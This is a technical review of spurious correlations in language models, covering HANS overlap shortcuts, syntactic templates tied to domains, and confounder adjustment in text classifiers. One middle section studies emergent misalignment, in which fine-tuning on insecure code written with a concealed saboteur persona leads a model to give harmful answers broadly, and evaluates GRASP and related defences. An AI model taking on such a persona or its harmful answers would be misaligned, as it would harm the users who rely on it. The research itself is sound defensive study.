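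HANS may overstate how much models depend on overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* reports that models fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 56.2% on high-overlap non-entailments from HANS, but 93.6% on MultiNLI non-entailments in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. Unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the gap, because HANS requires models to understand passives and adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI. But models may also score well on the MultiNLI pairs by using negation as a shortcut. When a long hypothesis copies the premise and inserts "not", overlap is high, and a model can label the pair from the negation without working out the sentence structure.

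### Too few counterexamples, or no grasp of the syntax?

Min and colleagues consider two competing explanations for BERT's failure. Under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT extracts the relevant syntax from a sentence but has seen too few training pairs in which syntax decides the label. A few examples of one construction should then help with others. Under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, the pretrained model lacks some of the syntactic information, so each construction should need many examples of its own.

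McCoy and colleagues thought the shortage of counterexamples was the more likely explanation, because earlier work had found that BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They then added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to MultiNLI's training set, increasing it by about 8%. After training on the larger set, BERT scored 100% in all six HANS categories, and ESIM at least 99%. DA reached only 26% on the overlap non-entailments, as expected for a model that doesn't represent word order.

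BERT may have memorised the templates, so they also withheld some templates from the added data and tested on those. BERT scored 97% on withheld non-entailments with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" paired with "The doctors saw the manager". But when the added passive pairs were all non-entailments, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, although it had labelled such pairs almost perfectly before the data was added. When the added passive pairs were all entailments, it got every non-entailed one wrong. The added data had created a new artifact, in which the passive itself indicated the label.

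Min and colleagues used far fewer examples and took them from MultiNLI. They swapped the subject and object of a sentence and labeled the original and swapped versions as a non-entailment pair. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Some of these labels were wrong, since if a buyer meets a seller, the seller also meets the buyer, but accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. The next table shows BERT's accuracy, in percent, on HANS non-entailments after training with different numbers of added pairs.

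| HANS non-entailments | None added | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrases | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Relative clauses | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Passives | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| All subsequence cases | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| All constituent cases | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |

The gains on prepositional phrases and relative clauses support the missed-connection explanation, because the added pairs targeted neither construction. For passives, Min and colleagues accept the other explanation, that BERT's pretraining may not have given it a usable representation of them. Adding 1,215 pairs also lowered accuracy on the overlap cases that are entailments from 96% to 77%, and overall HANS accuracy rose only from 57% to 62%. BERT had partly learned to rely less on overlap in general, which is easier than learning which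 overlap cases are not entailments.

Another experiment suggests that the bias towards entailment comes from fine-tuning. In *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022), BERT had no strong preference before any task training, scoring 57.5% on HANS entailments and 53.1% on non-entailments. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples was enough to instil the bias, changing the scores to 98.3% and 3.3%. Before fine-tuning, however, BERT was barely better than chance on MultiNLI, so its balanced HANS scores do not show that it could use syntax for inference.

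### Differences between training runs

A single HANS score can mislead because it can vary widely between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT. Accuracy on MultiNLI ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. Accuracy on HANS's overlap non-entailments ranged from 5% to 55%, and on the examples that swap subject and object it ranged from 0% to 66%. Choosing the run with the best MultiNLI score would therefore not reliably find one that handles syntax well.

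These runs appear to have reached different kinds of solution. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) describes blending the weights of pairs of models chosen from the five best and five worst on the overlap non-entailments. Models that relied on overlap were well connected to one another, meaning error stayed low along the line between their weights. They were poorly connected to the models that generalised better.

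The training software and schedule matter too. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, note that published HANS scores for the base version of BERT range from 50.0% to 62.5%. Their own two training programs gave averages of 54% and 69%, with almost the same accuracy on MultiNLI. If a remedy beats a BERT score from another paper by ten points, the whole gain may therefore come from a difference in set-up. The problem persists under standard training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scores 52.4% on HANS, and only 9.5% on overlap non-entailments. Applying a debiasing method raises the second figure to 54.3%.

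### What stronger pretraining changes

Tu and colleagues compared models with different amounts of pretraining. They fine-tuned each model for up to 20 passes through MultiNLI and averaged the results over five runs. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on about ten times as much text.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
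| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Long fine-tuning contributed to these scores. BERT-base stopped improving on MultiNLI after about three passes through the training data but kept improving on HANS until around the tenth, because it learned the rare counterexamples more slowly than the other examples. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) also reports that models rely less on overlap when they are larger or trained longer. Size does not fully explain the scores, however, since Bhargava and colleagues found that BERT models with 4 to 42 million parameters all stayed near 50%, while ALBERT, a related model with 11 million, scored between 67% and 69%.

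Tu and colleagues then removed the non-entailments with the highest overlap from the training data. After they removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS, whereas removing as many random examples did not hurt performance. Pretraining seems to help models learn more from the few counterexamples they see, but it does not replace those examples. Reweighting MultiNLI also depends on the counterexamples already in the dataset, since it cannot add missing constructions.

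Pretraining also does not help equally with every kind of overlap. Tu and colleagues trained models to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, then tested them on pairs with the same words in a different order. RoBERTa-large scored 39.5%, slightly below the 40.6% of BERT without pretraining. The training data contained 247 counterexamples, but models probably need more because the test sentences are longer than those in HANS (20.7 words on average, compared with 9.2) and their grammar is more complex.

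### Large language models

Large language models can attempt HANS from a prompt, without training on MultiNLI. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reported that a model with 530 billion parameters scored at chance (51.6%) with no examples in the prompt, but reached 73.2% with several.

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported accuracy separately for entailments and non-entailments. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97% of entailments and all non-entailments in the overlap cases, and 96% and 74% in the subsequence cases. Llama 2 Chat 13B still behaved much like the models of 2019, correctly labelling 99.7% of entailments but only 6% of non-entailments in the subsequence cases. Mistral 7B had the opposite bias in the overlap cases, with 54% accuracy on entailments and 96% on non-entailments.

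Examples in the prompt did not always help. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three examples from MultiNLI, its accuracy fell from 84% to 39% on overlap non-entailments but rose from 70% to 93% on entailments. But in *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that even one example improved the HANS scores of Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models. They drew examples from the benchmarks' own data, so their prompts could include HANS pairs in which overlap misleads, which may explain the difference. They also found almost no HANS text in the pretraining data of two similar models they had trained themselves, so memorisation is unlikely to explain those models' good scores.

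In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o without examples and obtained 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI. The gap is wider than it looks, because guessing yields 50% on HANS and only 33% on MultiNLI. Adding a machine-generated graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered the MultiNLI score to 75%. The HANS score rose mainly because GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" more often. An overall HANS score can therefore improve through a bias towards "non-entailment".

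*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (April 2026) reported 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned model with about a billion parameters. Amplifying the internal components that process certain long-distance grammatical relations, such as the link between "who" and its verb, raised this to 54.9%. The gain fits the idea that the model has syntactic information it does not fully use, but it is small and may again hide a shift between labels. Both GPT-4o and Gemma 3 1B are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how those models would do.

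## Instruction-tuned models: sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Models that fail on HANS use the overlap between two sentences as a cue for a label. A model can also use the grammatical pattern of a single sentence as a cue for a question's subject area. A language model should answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?" *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense, but it has the same parts of speech in the same order: adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle.

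A simpler explanation for the example could be that "Paris" and "France" appear together so often that a model says "France" whenever it reads "Paris", whatever the grammar. Shaib and colleagues therefore ran experiments that kept the names the same and changed the sentence pattern.

### Syntactic templates and domains

A syntactic template is a sequence of part-of-speech tags that recurs often in a corpus. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) extract templates by tagging every word, counting the tag sequences of a given length (four to eight tags), and keeping the 100 most frequent. One such sequence matches both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which share only the word "a". About 75% of the templates in the output of OLMo-7B, a model with public training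 data, are also common in its pretraining data, compared with 34% of other sequences chosen at random. The model had already learned these templates by its first saved checkpoint.

Templates cause harm only when they predict something they should not, and instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model on tasks phrased as instructions) can create such a link. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), an early and influential case, used 62 existing datasets and ten handwritten instruction templates for each. Every example was put into one of its own dataset's ten templates at random. Each template has fixed wording with slots for the content, so it also fixes most of a part-of-speech sequence. A model can then often tell which dataset an example came from by its phrasing alone.

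Shaib and colleagues call a template t spuriously predictive in a domain d when P(t|d) is much larger than P(t). A domain can be a subject area such as geography or, in instruction data, a source dataset. The logarithm of P(t|d)/P(t) is the PMI of the template and the domain. Gururangan and colleagues calculated the same quantity for words and labels in SNLI.

### One template per domain

For a controlled experiment, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia. The 21,606 training examples cover 10,225 subjects and 17 relations, such as country, occupation and genre. Each relation served as a domain and had its own single template. The researchers deliberately kept the wording neutral. Sentences about a country, for example, describe two things only as associated, because "is located in" would reveal the domain. They tested the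 models on five variants of each template.

| Variant | Wording for the country relation, where the answer is "Japan" |
|---|---|
| Exact | Nintendo is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonym | Nintendo is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | Nintendo is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
| Disfluent | Nintendo operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
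| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Nintendo and … |

The first four variants share a part-of-speech sequence. The paraphrase changes that sequence but keeps the meaning. In-domain tests put a pair of names into the template for its own relation. Cross-domain tests put the pair into another relation's template, for example by putting a company and its country into the template for genres. The next table gives the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 models.

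| Model | Test | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | In-domain | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B | Cross-domain | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B | In-domain | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B | Cross-domain | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B | In-domain | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B | Cross-domain | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

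With exact templates, the 13B model's score fell from 0.94 in-domain to 0.40 cross-domain. The smallest model's score fell almost as much, so greater size did not prevent the drop. The versions without earlier instruction tuning showed similar drops.

The argument that syntax is responsible rests on the synonym and antonym columns. A model that used the meaning of the sentence should respond differently when antonyms replace the key words. The 13B model scored 0.93 in-domain with both synonyms and antonyms, and the two variants share a part-of-speech sequence.

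This is reasonable evidence, but the antonym sentences are a weaker test than their name suggests. In the country example, "lack" and "detachment" cancel out, so the sentence still roughly asserts an association. The disfluent sentences are a bigger problem because they also have the same tag sequence, yet the 13B model got only 13% of them right in-domain. If the sequence were enough to trigger the answer, the model would do about as well on them as on the antonym sentences. The antonym wording keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the original, whereas the disfluent wording keeps only "to", so the models may depend on these grammatical words as much as on the abstract pattern.

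"Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore not typical of the experiment's results. Zewe writes in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often still gave the correct answer to complete nonsense. The antonym scores fit that description much better than the disfluent scores.

The cross-domain errors show clearly that the models had linked templates to relations. One prompt put Catalonia into the template for "instance of", which ends "with its corresponding". The expected answer was "Spain", but the 7B model wrote "province". That is a sensible completion for a model that has learned to use this template to say what kind of thing something is, and nothing else in the sentence indicates that the answer should be a country. The experiment establishes that a model can learn a link between template and domain, but it is weaker evidence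 that the link would override a clear meaning, because the neutral sentences had little meaning to override.

### A test for finished models

Shaib and colleagues also devised a test for models whose training they did not control. The tester needs to know which instruction templates a model saw, but not how often each template appeared with particular content. The tester puts every input into every template. For each input, the templates that lead to a correct answer count as in-domain and the others as cross-domain. The tester drops inputs that the model answers correctly with every template, then tries the other four variants of the templates in both groups.

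Different faults should produce different patterns of scores. A model that has learned the task properly should do well on synonyms and paraphrases, and badly on antonyms and nonsense, both in-domain and cross-domain. High scores everywhere suggest the model has memorised which answer belongs to which input. A model that has tied syntax to a domain should score well in-domain even on antonyms and nonsense, but its scores should fall sharply cross-domain. A model that has tied particular words to a domain should score well in-domain only on the exact and synonym versions.

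The test data came from FlanV2, a later instruction collection that also matches examples to a fixed set of templates. The table shows results for two parts of FlanV2: Sentiment140, a tweet classification task, and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. Each cell gives the in-domain score followed by the cross-domain score.

| Model | Dataset | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
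|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Sentiment140 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | e-SNLI | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | Sentiment140 | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | e-SNLI | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.74 | 0.33 / 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Sentiment140 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.67 |
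| Llama-4-Maverick | e-SNLI | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.73 |

Shaib and colleagues conclude that OLMo-2-7B and GPT-4o rely on links between syntax and domain. They read Llama-4-Maverick's nearly unchanged e-SNLI scores as memorisation.

The drops on synonyms are large, but some drop is almost inevitable because of how the test forms its groups. The cross-domain templates are by definition the ones the model has already failed with, and close rewordings of them will tend to fail too, whatever caused the first failure. So these drops show that the models are sensitive to wording, which may have nothing to do with domains.

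The antonym and disfluent columns should be stronger evidence, but they do not fit the diagnosis well. OLMo-2-7B scored only 0.46 and 0.15 in-domain on Sentiment140, which looks more like a model that has tied words, rather than sentence patterns, to a domain. GPT-4o comes closer to the syntactic pattern on e-SNLI, with 0.89 on both, but it did far worse there when the instruction made sense. A correct label after a garbled instruction is also not necessarily a mistake. One antonym prompt asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" and offered positive, negative and neutral. GPT-4o-mini named the tweet's actual sentiment, as a person might if they took the "not" for a typing error.

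Some of the scores also seem to be based on very few prompts. Llama-4-Maverick's scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of one sixth in-domain and of one ninth cross-domain.

OLMo-2-7B is the only one of these models known to have trained on both datasets, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. A link between template and domain can explain a drop in performance only if the model saw the templates in training. The researchers also found that this link affected whether models refused harmful requests. They did not test reasoning models.

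### Changing the instruction data

Retraining a model on altered data gives more direct evidence about causes. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with Tülu 3, an open model whose instruction data is all public. About 250 training prompts ask about false inventions, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the training responses deny the claim. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when the question had the same form. Removing the false-invention prompts made such errors rarer, as did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. Every retrained model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

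Murray and colleagues also reformatted 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which mostly call for one-word answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was not trained on that data, hardly changed, so the new format had not simply made the questions harder. The test for finished models lacks such a control.

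More recent models have similar problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 2 + 5 = 7 in all 20 trials when asked "Is 2+5=7?", but in none when asked "Can 2+5=7?" Murray and colleagues found such cues in the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3, so scale did not remove them. Later reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others.

Shaib and colleagues recommend training on more varied syntax within each domain, though they did not try it. Later work has begun to study such training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning with one template per dataset from fine-tuning with several templates for the same example. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) compares ways of training on such data by the model's best, worst and average scores across templates.

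However, varying the templates within a domain may not be enough. If two datasets have ten templates each and share none, the template still identifies the dataset. To make P(t|d) equal P(t), the datasets would have to use the same templates in the same proportions. This applies the balancing remedy from SNLI to templates instead of words.

### Removing a correlation that nobody has labelled

Balancing works only for a cue that someone has noticed. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that finds and blocks a spurious correlation without labels for it. Its main application is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 in a model trained to write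 insecure code.

In Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' causal account, the confounder is the curator's intent. The specification for the insecure-code dataset required subtle, hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer. This determined both the task (writing vulnerable code) and a persona (someone who conceals harm). Every example contains both, so a model cannot use the data to distinguish them. Backdoor adjustment cannot help because no examples have the task without the persona. Betley and colleagues separately created such examples by presenting the same insecure code as teaching material, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

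The account also explains why the effect spreads to other subjects. The probability of a response to a prompt x is a weighted average over personas p, just as an ordinary classifier's prediction is a weighted average over sources. Fine-tuning on data with a single persona raises that persona's weight P(p|x) for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to code.

The method, called GRASP, builds on LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction matrix ΔW at each of many sites in the network. It has three stages:

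1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. At each site, compute the singular value decomposition of ΔW, which breaks the matrix into directions ranked by size. Keep the vectors u and v of the largest direction and discard everything else from this first run.
3. Fine-tune again from the start, and at every step subtract from the gradient g its component in that direction: g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

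The largest direction should be the persona's if three assumptions hold. The persona has to push the weights in the same direction in every example, the task has to spread over many directions, and the persona's push has to be much stronger than the task's. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues defend the last of these by arguing that a pretrained model already expects code but does not expect every piece of code to come from a saboteur. Surprising features produce large gradients. If u_S and v_S are the persona's true directions, the overlap satisfies

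|u·u_S| |v·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖ / (ᾱ√r) − noise

where ᾱ is the average strength of the persona's push, ‖μ_T‖ the size of the average task gradient, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. With a persona five times as strong as the task and a task spread over 16 directions, the overlap is at least 0.9 before noise. More data reduces the noise but not the middle term.

If the shortcut is weaker than the task, the theorem's guarantee does not apply, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider an advantage. But the algorithm would still block the largest direction it found, which could be part of the task. They suggest inspecting the direction before removing it, which brings back some of the human judgement the method was meant to avoid. Links between templates and domains would also fit the assumptions poorly, because if each domain has its own template, there is no reason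 to expect one dominant direction. A version of GRASP for several directions does exist in theory.

GRASP stops fine-tuning from adding to a persona's direction in the model's internal activations, but leaves whatever the pretrained model already represents along that direction. Other methods delete the direction. GRASP is meant to remove the correlation and keep the feature, which the model may need for legitimate purposes. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three datasets.

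| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect, standard | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, standard | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Right-leaning finance posts | 0.473 right-leaning | 0.397 | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

The strongest result came from the insecure-code test on a model with 32 billion parameters, where GRASP removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task score. With incoherent replies included, the standard model's misalignment rate was 59.1%, and GRASP reduced this to zero too. For a version that took its direction from labelled examples, the misalignment rate rose from 0.6% after one pass through the training data to 3.3% after two.

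The medical result is more mixed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave few misaligned answers to begin with, about 20 out of 800. Deleting the same direction from its activations during training left more misalignment than GRASP did (1.3%) but produced a better task score (2.85 against 2.28). The task was to give subtly wrong medical advice, and the score measures how closely the model followed that specification.

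For the political experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained the same small model on 3,407 finance posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning, and then asked it about subjects such as immigration and gun control. The share of right-leaning responses was 0.336 before fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning raised that share, and GRASP cut the increase by more than half. GRASP also produced better financial advice than standard fine-tuning, but the model did better still before any fine-tuning, with a score of 1.69. Because the original model was better on both measures, the experiment shows that GRASP reduced the damage from a poor dataset, but it does not show that the model learned a useful task.

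Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, obtained a conflicting result with a 14-billion-parameter model. Blocking a set of persona directions in the weight gradient had almost no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without blocking. Removing the directions from the activations throughout training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but the model also stopped showing the narrow behaviour it was trained for. Nadaf took the directions from the model before fine-tuning, by contrasting a reckless speaker with a cautious one, and trained only two kinds of weight matrix in the gradient experiment. GRASP takes its directions from the fine-tuning update and covers seven kinds. Both results can therefore be right, but success seems to depend heavily on how one chooses the directions.

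Nadaf's data also weaken the evidence for the causal account. In fine-tuning runs on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned. With the educational framing, which should have prevented misalignment, between 4.5% and 8.0% were. However, the gradients at the first training step differed in the expected direction, so the curator's intent may matter in this model without showing up in its answers.

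Such a block may not last. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that constraining a small set of internal features reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not see it return, but they trained for at most three passes through the data. Stopping training early is simpler, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that it works for insecure code. With medical advice, however, misalignment appeared early in training and could not be separated from learning the task.

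## Adjusting text classifiers for a recorded confounder

GRASP looks for an unrecorded confounder. When the training data include the confounder, backdoor adjustment is much simpler and needs only two extra features in an ordinary classifier. Landeiro and Culotta developed this method in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016) for classifiers that predict something about people from what they write.

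*Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that predicts from tweets whether someone smokes. In the training data, 90% of the women and 50% of the men smoke, but among new users only 10% of the women do, so words that women use more often would mislead a standard classifier. Each user's gender is known during training but not at prediction time, so the classifier cannot simply take gender as an input.

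### The algorithm

The method assumes a label y and a confounder z with two values each. It has five steps:

1. Represent each text as a vector x of zeros and ones that records which words it contains.
2. Add two features, c₀ and c₁. For a text with z = 0, set c₀ to a chosen number v₁ and c₁ to 0. For a text with z = 1, do the reverse.
3. Fit a regularised logistic regression to estimate P(y|x, z).
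4. Estimate P(z) by counting how often each value occurs in the training data.
5. For a new text, compute the prediction once with z = 0 and once with z = 1, then average the two using P(z) as weights.

The last step is the backdoor formula. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up to get the log-odds of the label. Regularisation penalises large weights, so training maximises

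Σᵢ log P(yᵢ|xᵢ, zᵢ) − λₓ Σ θₓ² − λ_z Σ θ_z²

where θₓ are the weights of the words, θ_z those of the two added features, and λₓ and λ_z set the strength of the penalties.

This is a limited form of stratification. Each word has one weight for both groups, and the added features only raise or lower the log-odds for a whole group. The classifier can therefore learn each word's weight from all the data, but unlike separate classifiers for each value of z, it can't capture differences between the groups in how a word relates to the label.

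### Why words related to the confounder lose weight

Landeiro and Culotta use weight undertraining, a known problem in regularised models, to explain why two features can make a difference among thousands of words. When one feature predicts the label very well, the weights of weaker, overlapping features stay smaller than they should be. Their example is an early self-driving system that relied on a prominent ditch beside the road during training and performed poorly where there was no ditch.

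Landeiro and Culotta deliberately use undertraining. If the confounder z is gender, the two added gender features predict much of what gendered words would otherwise predict, so the weights of those words shrink. At prediction time, the method averages over both genders, so the gender features cannot favour one gender's label rate.

The number v₁ controls how strongly this happens. Suppose gender should shift the log-odds by an amount a. One gender feature with value v₁ needs a weight of a/v₁, and the penalty on that weight is proportional to a²/v₁². A hundred gendered words in the same text could produce the same shift with weights of a/100 each, for a total penalty proportional to a²/100. With v₁ = 1, the penalty for using the words is a hundred times smaller, which favors leaving part of the gender effect on them. With v₁ = 10, the penalties are equal, and the gender features have the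 advantage of recording gender exactly.

On the Twitter data described below, accuracy under a large shift was low for v₁ below 0.1, then rose by about 15 points as v₁ increased and levelled off from v₁ = 10. Here, strong adjustment means v₁ = 10, which Landeiro and Culotta call BAZ10, and plain adjustment means v₁ = 1.

### What the added features absorb

Undertraining explains why some weights shrink, but not why the remaining weights should still be right after a shift. Bayes' rule helps with this. It splits the log-odds into two parts:

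log [P(y=1|x, z) / P(y=0|x, z)] = log [P(x|y=1, z) / P(x|y=0, z)] + log [P(y=1|z) / P(y=0|z)]

The likelihood ratio, on the left of the plus sign, measures how much better the text fits one label than the other within a group. The base-rate term, on the right, is the same for every text in the group.

To create a confounding shift, Landeiro and Culotta select texts by their label y and confounder z, without regard to the words x. This changes the base rates P(y|z) but leaves P(x|y, z) unchanged. If the model fits well, the z features account for the base-rate term and the word weights represent only the likelihood ratio, which remains valid after the shift.

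In the earlier two-source example, 80% of texts in source A and 20% in source B are positive. Without regularisation, logistic regression would learn these weights for the word common in A, for "excellent" and for the sources:

| Feature | Source left out | Source included |
|---|---|---|
| The word common in A | 2.09 | 0 |
| "excellent" | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Source A | – | +1.39 |
| Source B | – | −1.39 |

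The weight of 2.09 is the difference in log-odds between texts with and without the word, ln(0.74/0.26) − ln(0.26/0.74). Once the model includes the source as a feature, the word adds no information and its weight falls to 0. The source features now carry the log-odds of the base rates, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The weight of "excellent" does not change because the word is equally informative in both sources.

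A text without "excellent" now has a 0.63 probability of being positive if it came from A and a 0.10 probability if it came from B. The average is still 0.36. The two sources are equally common and their base-rate terms are equal and opposite, so the average exceeds one half exactly when the likelihood ratio favours "positive". The predicted label therefore depends only on the part of the log-odds that the shift does not change.

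Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) remove the base rate more directly in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*. They subtract from each label's score the logarithm of how often that label occurs with the input's confounder value in training. They prove that, if each input has a single confounder value, this rule maximises the average accuracy over all combinations of label and confounder.

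Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, define this kind of shift formally. They consider every distribution in which the association between label and confounder may change, while the label's overall frequency and the way the two produce the input stay fixed. They then give each training example the weight

u(y, z) = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z)

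which makes label and confounder independent. In the two-source example, each positive text from A gets a weight of 0.625 and each positive text from B a weight of 2.5, so the 800 and 200 texts count equally. Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor for the reweighted distribution has the same expected loss under every shift in the family. The proof assumes that the input contains a part that depends on the label alone and that a model could recover in full. This is the theory behind balancing a dataset, which the repairs to SNLI attempted phrase by phrase.

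### Why the causal formula is not enough

Pearl's formula assumes that P(y|x, z) stays the same, but confounding shift changes it because it includes the base-rate term. For example, when the two sources swap their label rates, the probability that a text from source A with the first word is positive falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The adjusted prediction can therefore be wrong after a shift even if the confounder satisfies the backdoor criterion.

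This problem does not appear in the example because the two sources are the same size. If A supplied 80% of the texts, adjustment would give a text with no relevant words a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of being positive, but the correct probability after the swap would be 0.32. Landeiro and Culotta exclude such cases from their sampled experiments by keeping the overall frequencies of the label and the confounder the same in training and testing, so their results are evidence only about shifts in the association between label and confounder.

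Landeiro and Culotta do not interpret their predictions causally, noting that it would be strange to say that using a word causes someone to belong to a class. When the label is a person's city, the city presumably influences the words, as when people mention Brooklyn because they live near it. The log-odds argument also works in that direction because it only requires P(x|y, z) to stay stable, which is most plausible when the label and confounder both influence the text.

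### Predicting a Twitter user's city

In the main experiment, the classifier predicted whether a Twitter user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. Landeiro and Culotta collected about 466,000 tweets from the two cities over four days in June 2015 and inferred gender from users' first names. They gathered up to 3,200 tweets per user and kept 6,000 users, with equal numbers for each combination of city and gender.

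They drew training and test samples from this balanced set, and the share of men who lived in New York ranged from 10% to 90% across samples. They measured the shift as the difference between the training and test correlations of gender with city. This difference reached 1.6 when a strong correlation reversed. They averaged accuracy over five random splits for each combination of training and test bias. The table compares the methods when the difference was at least 0.6.

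| Method | How it treats gender | Accuracy compared with strong adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adjustment | Adds gender features with v₁ = 10, then averages over gender | – |
| Subsampling | Discards users until all four combinations are equally common | About equal |
| Plain adjustment | Adds gender features with v₁ = 1, then averages over gender | About 15 points lower |
| Standard logistic regression | Ignores gender | About 20 points lower |
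| Matching | Pairs users of the same gender from different cities and learns to tell them apart | About 20 points lower |
| Sum-out | Predicts city and gender jointly, then adds up over gender | Up to 30 points lower |

In one setting, adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. When training and test data had the same correlation, strong adjustment lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points at most.

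Subsampling did well even though it discards much of the training data. At a bias of 90%, making all four combinations equally common leaves only a fifth of the training users. Estimating weights for individual words evidently did not require the full sample here.

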